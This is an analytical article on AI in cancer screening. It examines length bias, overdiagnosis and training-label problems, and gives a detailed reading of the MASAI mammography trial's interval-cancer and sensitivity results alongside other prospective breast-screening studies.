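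A rising score doesn't prove that a tumour is present either. Constance Lehman and her colleagues tracked scores from a model designed to estimate five-year cancer risk. According to HealthDay's *AI-based risk scores from screening mammograms predict cancer risk* (2026), these scores also rose over time in women who developed cancer and stayed stable in those who did not.

Checking where the software flagged an abnormality gives better evidence. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not do this, but Norwegian researchers have. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues, 2024), a study of 116,495 women, reports higher scores in the breast that later developed cancer than in the other one, four to six years before detection. A woman's genes and hormones affect both breasts, so they can't easily explain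 the difference.

In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied 281 women whose cancers were found at screening and who had mammograms from two and four years earlier. One of their two AI models was the same version of Lunit's software that Hickman's team used. Each model gave about one woman in six a score in the top 10% at both earlier screens. Among these women, the models marked the site of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of cases four years before diagnosis, and in 81% and 75% two years before.

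Many early flags therefore point to the right place. But only 26 or 27 of the 281 women, a little under 10%, had a correct mark four years early. Even a correct mark doesn't prove that a tumour was present, since it may show a harmless change that later became cancerous. Two radiologists who knew where each cancer later appeared reviewed the images from four years earlier, and they saw nothing at the site in 73% of the flagged cases.

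The software also marks many harmless changes. A companion study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 120 mammograms with very high scores from women who had no cancer diagnosis in the next six years. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone. Calcifications are usually benign, though they were also an early sign of some of the cancers in the other study.

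The cancers flagged early look fairly slow-growing, as length bias would predict. Of the 53 invasive ones in the location study, only 10 were grade 3, the most aggressive grade. The study has no comparison group of cancers without early flags, and Martiniussen and colleagues warn that cancers showing signs years ahead may not be typical. But about a quarter of the flagged cancers had spread to the lymph nodes by diagnosis, so finding them earlier might have helped.

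Predicting risk can be useful even when it doesn't show a doctor where to operate. A clinic can offer high-scoring women an MRI scan, which finds cancers that mammograms miss. Hall cites a study that selected women for MRI using another AI score, which combined signs of cancer, breast density and risk. The scans found 64 additional cancers per 1,000 examinations. That is a high yield, but MRI finds slow-growing tumours more easily than fast-growing ones, for the same reason that mammograms do.

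### Could AI find the fast tumours?

Even with length bias, AI may find some fast-growing tumours. Radiologists overlook some cancers that are visible on the mammogram, including fast-growing ones. The next screen may still detect an overlooked slow tumour, but a fast one will probably cause symptoms first. An AI system that found these overlooked cancers could therefore be especially valuable for patients with fast-growing tumours.

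*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of stored mammograms, provides some evidence for this. It included 305 interval cancers, the group in which fast-growing tumours are most common. The software gave its highest score to 40.0% of the mammograms taken before these cancers appeared, compared with 9.1% of mammograms from women with a negative screening result. It therefore flagged about a third of the interval cancers beyond those it would have flagged by chance.

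But interval cancers also include slower tumours that readers missed, and those are the ones most likely to have been visible at the last screen. A mammogram can also get a high score because of something other than the cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues cite a Swedish study of interval cancers where the previous mammogram had the top AI score and, on review, showed minimal signs of cancer. The AI had marked the place where the cancer was later found in only half of these cases.

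The effect on length bias also depends on how the software finds extra tumours. Suppose it detects tumours at a smaller size than a radiologist can, which lengthens the fast tumours' one-year phase to a year and a half. If slow tumours grow at a quarter of the speed, their phase goes from four years to six. A single screen would then find 50 more fast tumours and 200 more slow ones, the same four-to-one ratio as before, so length bias would not be reduced.

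Researchers could test the argument on stored scans by reporting the grade and subtype of the interval cancers that AI marked in the right place. If AI finds fast tumours that readers missed, the marked cancers should include at least as many grade 3 and triple-negative cancers, which tend to grow quickly, as the unmarked ones. The cancers that readers found at the same screens would be a useful second comparison.

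A stronger test is to use AI in live screening and count the interval cancers that follow, as the Swedish MASAI trial did. Finding fast-growing tumours at the screen should reduce interval cancers, especially aggressive ones. If AI mostly finds slow-growing tumours sooner, the number of interval cancers will barely change, and clinics will instead find fewer cancers at the next screen, unless the extra tumours would never have surfaced.

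## Overdiagnosis

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in the patient's lifetime. Detecting one is overdiagnosis. Correcting for lead time cannot account for overdiagnosis, because without the test the tumour would never have been diagnosed.

### Harmless cancers

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) gives two reasons why a cancer can be harmless. It may stop growing or shrink, for example because it outgrows its blood supply or the immune system contains it. Or it may keep growing, but the patient dies of something else before it causes symptoms, so a tumour that could kill a woman of 50 could be harmless in a woman of 88. Even a fast-growing cancer can therefore be an overdiagnosis if a test finds it when it is tiny, or in someone with little time left to live.

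An overdiagnosed cancer is real, unlike a false positive, so the hospital records the case as a success. The field's terminology blurs this distinction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "over-detection" for false positives in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, while *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* uses almost the same word for overdiagnosis.

Overtreatment is treating disease that did not need it. It often follows overdiagnosis. Doctors can sometimes avoid it by monitoring a small tumour instead of removing it, but the patient still has to live with a cancer diagnosis.

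Doctors can't tell which of their patients are overdiagnosed. They could be sure only if a patient went untreated and later died of another cause, but they treat nearly everyone. In a rare exception, some doctors in Japan became suspicious of how many neuroblastomas screening was finding, and offered the parents of 17 infants the choice of waiting. Eleven couples accepted, and all 11 tumours regressed.

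Overdiagnosis also raises survival figures. If 50 of 100 patients are alive after five years, survival is 50%. If screening adds 50 people with harmless cancers, all still alive at five years, survival rises to 67%, but the number of deaths is the same. The share of cancers found at an early stage also rises. Each of the 50 may believe that the test saved their life, so overdiagnosis can make a test more popular.

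Autopsies give an idea of how many harmless cancers there are to find. Welch and Black compared the share of people who had an undetected cancer when they died of something else with the lifetime risk of that cancer spreading to other organs or causing death.

| Cancer | Undetected cancer at autopsy | Lifetime risk of death or spread | Overdiagnosed if a test found every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, men over 60 | 30–70% | 4% | 87–94% |
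| Thyroid, ages 50–70 | 36–100% | 0.1% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Breast, women aged 40–70 | 7–39% | 4% | 43–90% |

The ranges are wide partly because some pathologists searched more thoroughly than others. In the breast studies, some examined fewer than 10 slices per breast and others more than 200. More sensitive software could have the same effect as cutting more slices.

### A race between symptoms and death

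A simple model shows how often death from another cause comes first. Suppose that a screen finds a cancer that would cause symptoms at a constant rate λ per year, so that the preclinical phase lasts 1/λ years on average. The patient also has a constant yearly risk μ of dying from something else. The chance of still having no symptoms after t years is e^(−λt), and the chance of dying from another cause at about that time is proportional to μe^(−μt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives:

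overdiagnosed share of screen-detected cancers = μ ÷ (μ + λ)

With a risk of death of 2% a year, μ is 0.02. If the preclinical phase averages 3 years, λ is 0.333 and the overdiagnosed share is about 6%. If it averages 10 years, λ is 0.1 and the share is about 17%. The longer lead time that developers advertise as the benefit of AI therefore increases overdiagnosis, even if every tumour is progressive.

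The patient's age matters at least as much. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (2026) gives the average English man's chance of dying within 15 years at several ages. The table shows the results of converting each chance into a constant yearly rate and applying the formula.

| Age | Chance of dying within 15 years | Overdiagnosed, 3-year phase | Overdiagnosed, 10-year phase |
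|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 59 | 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 64 | 30% | 7% | 19% |
| 70 | 49% | 12% | 31% |
| 80 | 89% | 31% | 60% |

These shares are somewhat too high for the 3-year phase, because a man's risk of death in the first few years is below his 15-year average. If AI re-reads patients' hospital scans and 10% of those patients die each year (an illustrative figure), a 3-year phase would mean that 23% of the cancers found are overdiagnosed.

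The formula leaves out cancers that never progress. If they make up a share p of the cancers found, the total becomes:

p + (1 − p) × μ ÷ (μ + λ)

A much more detailed American model provides a check on the simple formula. In *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022) estimated a mean preclinical phase of 6.6 years for progressive breast cancer. They attributed 6.1% of screen-detected cancers to non-progressive disease, and another 9.3% to progressive disease in women who would have died of something else first. The formula matches the 9.3% figure if μ is about 0.017, a plausible death rate for American women aged around 70.

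### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered thyroid scans as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* describes a 2014 report by Ahn, Kim and Welch in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate had stayed stable. Nearly all the cancers found through screening were papillary, a type that usually grows very slowly.

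Almost all the patients had treatment. About two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed and need replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers blood calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

In 2014, eight Korean doctors published an open letter blaming ultrasound screening for the apparent epidemic of thyroid cancer. Thyroid cancer operations fell by 35% over the next year, according to Literary Hub's *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that new diagnoses fell from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. The letter can't be the whole explanation, because diagnoses peaked two years before it, and Oh and colleagues describe the reason for the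 fall as controversial. But a real epidemic would be unlikely to shrink by almost half in three years.

If screening had been saving many lives, deaths should eventually have risen after it declined. Kim and colleagues report a rise, but only among diagnosed patients, from 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patients per year for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. The researchers worry that doctors may now be overlooking high-risk patients.

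Much of this rise is probably an artefact. When clinics stop finding harmless cancers, the patients they still diagnose are sicker on average. If diagnoses fall by 45% and deaths stay the same, deaths per patient rise 1.8-fold. The reported rise was 3.6-fold, so something else must have contributed. Follow-up ended in 2019, so follow-up of the 2018 patients mostly covered the first year or so after diagnosis, when people with advanced disease tend to die. But deaths within one year of diagnosis also rose, so short follow-up may not explain all of the remaining rise.

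Thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population are the better test. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which these deaths kept falling into the late 2010s, after diagnoses had dropped. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the disease can take well over a decade to kill.

There may also have been some real increase in the disease. The American Thyroid Association's *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public* reports that cancers found without screening rose by 18.7% during the boom, far less than those found by ultrasound. The boom may not be entirely over. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea*, found that diagnoses had recently started to climb again. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* reports 35,440 new cases in 2023, compared with 3,407 in 1999.

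The same problem developed more slowly in the United States. Francis, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer*, used a simulation to estimate that 72% to 94% of American cases between 1991 and 2019 were overdiagnosed, or roughly 550,000 to 730,000 people. They counted a cancer as overdiagnosed if it would not have killed the patient, even if it would have caused symptoms, so their estimate is higher than the usual definition would give.

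Kidney cancer is a closer parallel to AI that re-reads hospital scans, because nobody set out to screen for it. American diagnoses rose from 7.1 to 13.4 per 100,000 over 30 years, while deaths changed little in the last 15 of those years. Welch and Black attribute the rise mostly to abdominal scans ordered for other reasons. In one study they cite, researchers measured 53 kidney tumours on repeated CT scans before surgery. Twenty-one took more than two years to double in volume, and seven shrank.

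### What the software learns to call cancer

Like any other sensitive test, AI could find harmless cancers, but it has a further problem because it learns from images that people have labelled. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes two sources of labels for mammograms, the radiologist's degree of suspicion and the pathologist's report. The pathologist's report is more reliable because it excludes abnormalities that only looked like cancer on the mammogram. But pathologists judge how cells look at one moment, so their reports may not show whether a cancer would ever harm the patient.

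Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and H. Gilbert Welch made this argument in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2019. Healthcare IT News quotes them as saying there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. Pathologists have no gold standard for which early abnormalities matter, so a program trained on their diagnoses can learn only to reproduce those diagnoses. *Physician viewpoint*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes their conclusion that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it."

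Common measures of accuracy can favour programs that overdiagnose. Suppose pathologists label 100 tumours as cancer, of which 80 would eventually cause symptoms and 20 would not. One program finds 60 of the dangerous tumours and 5 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 65%. A second program finds the same 60 dangerous tumours and 17 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 77%. The second program scores higher on the test set only because it overdiagnoses 12 more patients.

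*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared an AI with pathologists on prostate biopsies. The AI identified all 109 slides that two expert pathologists had labelled malignant, and the consensus of 11 other pathologists identified 107. The two slides the consensus missed contained small areas of low-grade cancer, the kind least likely to harm the patient. The AI's advantage in sensitivity therefore came entirely from cancers that may not have needed to be found. However, two slides are too few to support a general conclusion, and finding a small low-grade area sometimes leads doctors to a larger tumour nearby.

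Labels are least certain for early disease. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspected melanomas. All eight agreed on only 424 of them, and they disagreed especially often about thin, early melanomas. A program trained on a single yes-or-no label for each lesion would not learn about this uncertainty.

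Overdiagnosis is less of a problem when the labelled cancers were found through symptoms. REDMOD was trained on people whose pancreatic cancer doctors had found in ordinary care, so few of its training cases were likely to be harmless. Breast archives are more mixed, because some cancers found at screening may have been overdiagnosed. Interval cancers are mostly found through symptoms, so sensitivity for them is a better guide to whether AI finds disease that matters. Training on symptomatic cancers doesn't fully solve the problem, because a harmless tumour may look just like a dangerous one.

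### Graded labels and outcomes

Adamson and Welch propose training AI to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. They regard disagreement among pathologists as useful information, because a patient has more reason for optimism when experts disagree about whether an early lesion is cancer than when the cancer is obvious to all of them. The melanoma study's researchers released the images with the panel's diagnoses, so developers could train a program to predict how many of the eight pathologists would call a lesion melanoma.

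Pathologists already sort prostate cancer into five grade groups, and many men in the lowest group choose monitoring over surgery. The 2026 biopsy tool assigns these groups as well as detecting cancer, so it could at least help doctors avoid overtreatment. In breast cancer, *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* (2023) warns that some AI risk tools don't separate invasive cancer from the early form, DCIS, and recommends predicting the risk of each subtype. But all of these labels describe how a tumour looks or what type it is, and even a low-grade tumour can progress.

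The more direct solution is to train models on what happened to patients. In 2022, Andre Esteva and colleagues trained one on biopsy images and clinical records from 5,654 men in five randomised trials of prostate cancer treatment. Their model predicted outcomes such as distant spread and death from the disease. But all of the men had been treated, so a good outcome could mean that the cancer was harmless or that the treatment worked. Training a model to identify cancers that can safely be left alone requires data on untreated patients. Such data exist mainly for small, low-risk tumours that doctors have agreed to monitor.

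Hospitals can try to reduce overdiagnosis without waiting for better labels. Welch and Black suggest ignoring very small abnormalities, or acting only on those that grow. Lung screening programmes already biopsy small nodules only if they grow. Software that measures growth accurately between scans might help, although waiting for a second scan uses up some of the lead time. None of the training studies described here changed patients' care, so they can't show whether better labels would mean fewer unnecessary operations.

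### How common is it in breast screening?

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from 0% to 54%, partly because researchers use different denominators. When Sweden's Malmö trial ended after 10 years, doctors had diagnosed 741 breast cancers in the group invited to mammography and 591 in the control group. Without overdiagnosis, this difference of 150 should have disappeared as the control group's slower-growing cancers caused symptoms, but 15 years later it was still 115. Those 115 extra cancers equal 16% of the 741 cancers diagnosed in the invited group, or 24% of the roughly 477 that screening had found.

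With counts of this size, chance could also easily have raised or lowered the excess by 70 cancers. The trial is therefore compatible with overdiagnosis of about 10% to 40% of screen-detected cancers, which covers most of the range in dispute.

Without a trial, researchers estimate overdiagnosis with one of two methods. The excess-incidence method compares the number of cancers diagnosed with the number expected without screening. Its estimates tend to be high. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so fewer cancers should be diagnosed among women who have recently left the programme. *Modelling the overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography screening* notes that studies which ignore this drop tend to give higher estimates. The expected number is also hard to estimate once most women attend screening. Bleyer and Welch used this method in 2012 to estimate that 31% of all breast cancers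 diagnosed in the United States were overdiagnosed.

The lead-time method instead models how tumours progress and how often women die of other causes, much as the formula above does. Earlier models of this kind gave estimates of 1% to 12%. Many were based on the assumption that every cancer would progress, which leaves out one of the two sources of overdiagnosis. When Ryser and colleagues made that assumption, their estimate fell from 15.4% of screen-detected cancers to 10.9%.

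Their estimate of 15.4% is for women screened every two years from age 50 to 74. The rate rises with age, as the formula predicts, from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last. They estimate a 1% chance that the true overall rate exceeds 30%. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* presents the study as a correction to the widely cited 30%.

That confidence depends on the model being right. Only 73 of the 718 cancers in the study were interval cancers, which provide much of the information about how fast tumours grow. Vratanar and Pohar Perme estimate that 30% of screen-detected cancers in Slovenia are non-progressive, about five times the 6.1% in the American model. The two programmes differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. About 15% seems a reasonable central estimate to me, and 30% is possible.

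The argument that overdiagnosis is overstated is stronger for invasive cancer than for in-situ disease. Ryser and colleagues note that ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) makes up about 20% of screen-detected cancers, and that researchers expect 70–80% of it to progress very slowly or not at all. Such cases alone would make up about 15% of screen-detected cancers, which leads Ryser and colleagues to suggest that overdiagnosis of invasive cancer may be infrequent, though they could not test this directly. In the Melbourne study, Edwards and colleagues classed 32.1% of screen-detected cases as potentially overdiagnosed, and about three-quarters of those were in situ. The extra cancers found with AI in the MASAI trial included some in-situ disease, so some of them may also be overdiagnosed. A similar concern applies to the small polyps that AI finds in colonoscopy.

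The number of women overdiagnosed for each death avoided is more useful to someone deciding whether to attend screening. In Malmö there were 115 overdiagnosed women and 62 fewer breast cancer deaths, or almost two to one. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (2023), a cohort study, reports a ratio of 1.25 to one. It also cites a European working group's estimate of four overdiagnosed women for every seven to nine deaths avoided. Welch and Black mention critics who put the ratio at ten to one.

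These figures describe the average cancer found by screening, so they do not apply directly to AI. A hospital that adds AI needs to know what share of the extra cancers it finds are overdiagnosed. That share will be higher than the average if the extra cancers are mostly smaller or slower-growing than the ones radiologists already find, and lower if they are mostly fast-growing tumours that a tired radiologist overlooked.

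### Why pancreatic cancer may be different

Most doctors think overdiagnosis is rare in pancreatic cancer, because the disease usually progresses quickly and kills most patients. The formula also gives a low rate. If the preclinical phase averages 1.3 years, about the same as REDMOD's 475 days, and 2% of patients die of other causes each year, only 2.5% of the cancers found would be overdiagnosed. Even if 10% die of other causes each year, as might happen in a very sick group, the figure is about 12%.

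Doctors once had similar reasons to expect little overdiagnosis of lung cancer. In a Mayo Clinic trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests, even after long follow-up, the screened group had 46 more lung cancers than the control group, about half the 90 that screening had found. In a Japanese population, CT later found almost ten times as many lung cancers as chest X-rays had found there before. The scans found cancer nearly as often in people who had never smoked as in smokers, although smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of it. More sensitive imaging had revealed slow-growing lung cancers that doctors had rarely seen before.

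The same could happen in the pancreas if AI moves detection much earlier. A test that could find the disease 10 years earlier, close to when Goenka thinks it begins, would overdiagnose about 17% of patients at a 2% yearly risk of death, even if every case was progressive. It would probably also pick up precursor lesions, which are common in older people and most of which never become cancer. Welch and Black similarly say that any overdiagnosis in cervical and bowel screening mainly involves precursors. A doctor can remove most bowel polyps during a colonoscopy, but removing part of the pancreas is major surgery that can cause diabetes and occasionally kills the patient.

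## Randomised trials of AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Researchers have tested AI in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy. None of these trials counted deaths, but the main breast trial followed women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed.

### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for mammograms at four sites in southwest Sweden, and all but 172 joined the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned the 105,934 participants to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

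In the AI group of the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

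Only 7.2% of the mammograms scored 10, so most needed a single reader. The radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (338 in total) and 5.0 in the standard group (262), an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and 76 more had cancer, so the AI group had only seven more false positives.

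MASAI's radiologists often overruled the software, as the arbitrators did in the NHS simulation with Google's system. They recalled only 39% of the women in the software's highest-risk category. Unlike the arbitrators, they could see each woman's score while reading. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

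Practice with the software may also have helped. In the interim results for the first 80,033 women, cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The rates for the full trial were 6.4 and 5.0, which implies rates of about 7.2 and 4.6 among the remaining quarter of the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the software and trusting it more, but a difference of this size between the earlier and later women could also be due to chance.

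### The "12% cut" in interval cancers

A screening service that nearly halves its reading workload could miss more tumours, which would then cause symptoms before the next appointment. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of these interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 without (93 women).

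The trial was designed to show non-inferiority. The researchers set a 20% margin in advance, so they had to rule out an interval cancer rate with AI more than 1.2 times the standard rate. They found a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.2, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion.

But the confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers with AI to an 18% increase. The p-value was 0.41, so if AI had no effect, about two trials in five would still produce a gap at least this large. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

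Many reports presented the ratio of 0.88 as an established 12% reduction. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* does so in its headline, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases". The Lancet's own press release, reprinted as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), claims that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Readers could easily take this to mean fewer breast cancers overall, but doctors diagnosed more in the AI group (420) than in the standard group (355). Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* calls the trial the first proof that AI improves breast cancer patients' outcomes, although MASAI did not measure what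 happened to patients after diagnosis.

The reduction may still be real. According to ecancer, radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. That would be 19 to 28 of the 93 in the standard group, so preventing 11 is plausible. By the same estimate, better reading could not catch most interval cancers, because they are invisible at the screen or have not yet formed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and found nothing on the earlier images in 41% of cases.

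Better software may not make much difference. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 87.1% and 45.0% for the old version.

A trial with a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction would need more than half a million women in each group. MASAI had about 53,000 in each. That was enough to test whether a screening service could safely give up most of its second readings, and the result is good evidence that it can, at least with experienced radiologists in a programme like Sweden's.

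### Accounting for the extra cancers

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than radiologists in the standard group (1.4 more per 1,000 women), but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years (0.2 fewer per 1,000). The AI group therefore had 65 more women with a cancer diagnosis. If AI had only found interval cancers sooner, each extra cancer found at screening would have meant one fewer interval cancer.

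The two groups were almost the same size and should have had about the same number of tumours. The 65 extra cancers could be ones that would otherwise have been found more than two years later, at a later screen or through symptoms, or they could be overdiagnosed. Some of the excess may be due to chance, since the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 120.

The next screening round should help to separate these explanations. Suppose it finds 260 cancers in the standard group. The AI group should then have about 195 if AI brought all 65 extra cancers forward from that round, or about 260 if all 65 were overdiagnosed. A gap of 65 would be unlikely to arise by chance. A gap of 30 would suggest a mixture but could easily be due to chance, so a single round may not settle the question. Slow tumours may also take longer to appear, which the Malmö trial's long follow-up allowed for.

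The comparison also depends on how clinics screen the standard group from now on. If they start using AI for everyone, it will find harmless cancers in those women too. The totals in the two groups would then converge even if all 65 were overdiagnoses. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says her team plans to study the next round and the longer-term rate of advanced cancer (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). The team's report will need to state which women were screened with AI in that round.

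### Why higher sensitivity doesn't settle it

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Unlike the fall in interval cancers, this difference is statistically significant. In a screening trial, researchers calculate sensitivity from the cancers they know about:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

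An overdiagnosed cancer adds one to both the top and the bottom of this fraction, which raises sensitivity. If every extra cancer found in MASAI had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, the AI group would have had 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Its sensitivity would have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%, even though no woman had benefited.

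More than four of the nearly seven percentage points gained would therefore appear even in this worst case. The other two come from the difference in interval cancers, which may be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, but it can't be used to detect overdiagnosis either, because it depends only on false positives.

### Which cancers were they?

The types of cancer that AI helped to find are the best argument against the worst case. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive (270 with AI against 217 without) and 23 were in situ (68 against 45). Hernström and colleagues stress that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is when treatment works best. The AI group also had more invasive cancers of aggressive types, including 16 triple-negative cancers against 6. Each group had 3 cases of the lowest-grade DCIS, but the AI group had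 32 of the highest grade against 20. High-grade DCIS is likely to become invasive, so finding it is more useful than finding low-grade DCIS.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, accepts this argument and says the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But one would also expect harmless cancers to be small and not to have spread to the lymph nodes. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

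Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening is a better test because it shows which types make up the excess of 65. Luminal A cancers are hormone-sensitive and usually slow-growing, and they have the best outlook. The table combines the counts from the two MASAI papers, and its second row includes a few invasive cancers that pathologists could not classify.

| | AI: found at screening | AI: interval | Standard: found at screening | Standard: interval | Difference in total |
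|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 | 7 | 45 | 4 | +26 |
| Luminal A or unclassified | 172 | 32 | 140 | 30 | +34 |
| Other invasive types | 98 | 43 | 77 | 59 | +5 |
| All cancers | 338 | 82 | 262 | 93 | +65 |

For the more aggressive types in the third row, the totals are nearly equal, at 141 with AI and 136 without. Screening with AI found 21 more of these cancers, and 16 fewer appeared between screens, as would be expected if AI detected dangerous tumours earlier. The fall from 59 to 43 in cancers between screens could still be due to chance, since the ratio's confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, and Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

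Almost all of the excess is in the first two rows. Radiologists found about 30 more luminal A cancers at the initial screen, but these cancers were no rarer between screens. This doesn't prove overdiagnosis, because slow tumours would often take more than two years to cause symptoms. The uncertainty about the 65 extra cancers therefore mostly concerns those least likely to kill.

As a rough estimate, about 11 of the 76 extra cancers would be harmless if they were overdiagnosed at 15%, a rate that seems reasonable for breast screening in general. The true figure is probably higher, because in situ disease made up 30% of the extra cancers, compared with 17% of those found by standard screening. If three-quarters of the 23 extra in situ cases would never have progressed, as researchers expect of DCIS in general, those cases alone would include about 17 harmless cancers. However, many of the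 in situ cases were high grade, which suggests that fewer of them were harmless.

The number of large tumours is another check, because finding more harmless cancers can't reduce it. Radiologists found 44 tumours over 2 cm at screening with AI and 48 without it. Another 38 and 48, respectively, were interval cancers, bringing the totals to 82 and 96. I find this the most encouraging comparison in the trial, although the difference of 14 could again be due to chance.

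### Other prospective breast studies

Other recent studies of AI in live screening have also found more cancers, but by smaller margins. The largest, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in Germany. AI-STREAM took place in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German screening unit that used Transpara alongside its two usual readers. The PRAIM figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the AI-STREAM detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026).

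| Study | Women | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,915 | Randomised groups | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | 463,094 | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | 24,543 | Same mammograms read both ways | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 15,356 | Same mammograms read both ways | 7.5 | 6.8 |

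PRAIM's size makes its result precise, and recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3 without it. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the main paper on the study, reports that radiologists chose whether to open each examination in the AI viewer. If they used the viewer more often for certain kinds of mammogram, the two groups of women would differ from the start. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

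Ciurescu and colleagues pooled studies separately by design. Detection increased by 22% in studies without random assignment (confidence interval 8% to 37%) and by 13% in randomised and paired studies (confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase). They note that confounding would produce this pattern. MASAI doesn't fit the pattern, because it has both the strongest design and the largest gain of the four studies in the table.

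In AI-STREAM and Lehnen's study, every woman was screened with AI. This design counts extra detections efficiently because each mammogram serves as its own control. But neither study had a comparison group screened without AI, so researchers can't do the accounting above or find out whether the extra detections led to fewer interval cancers.

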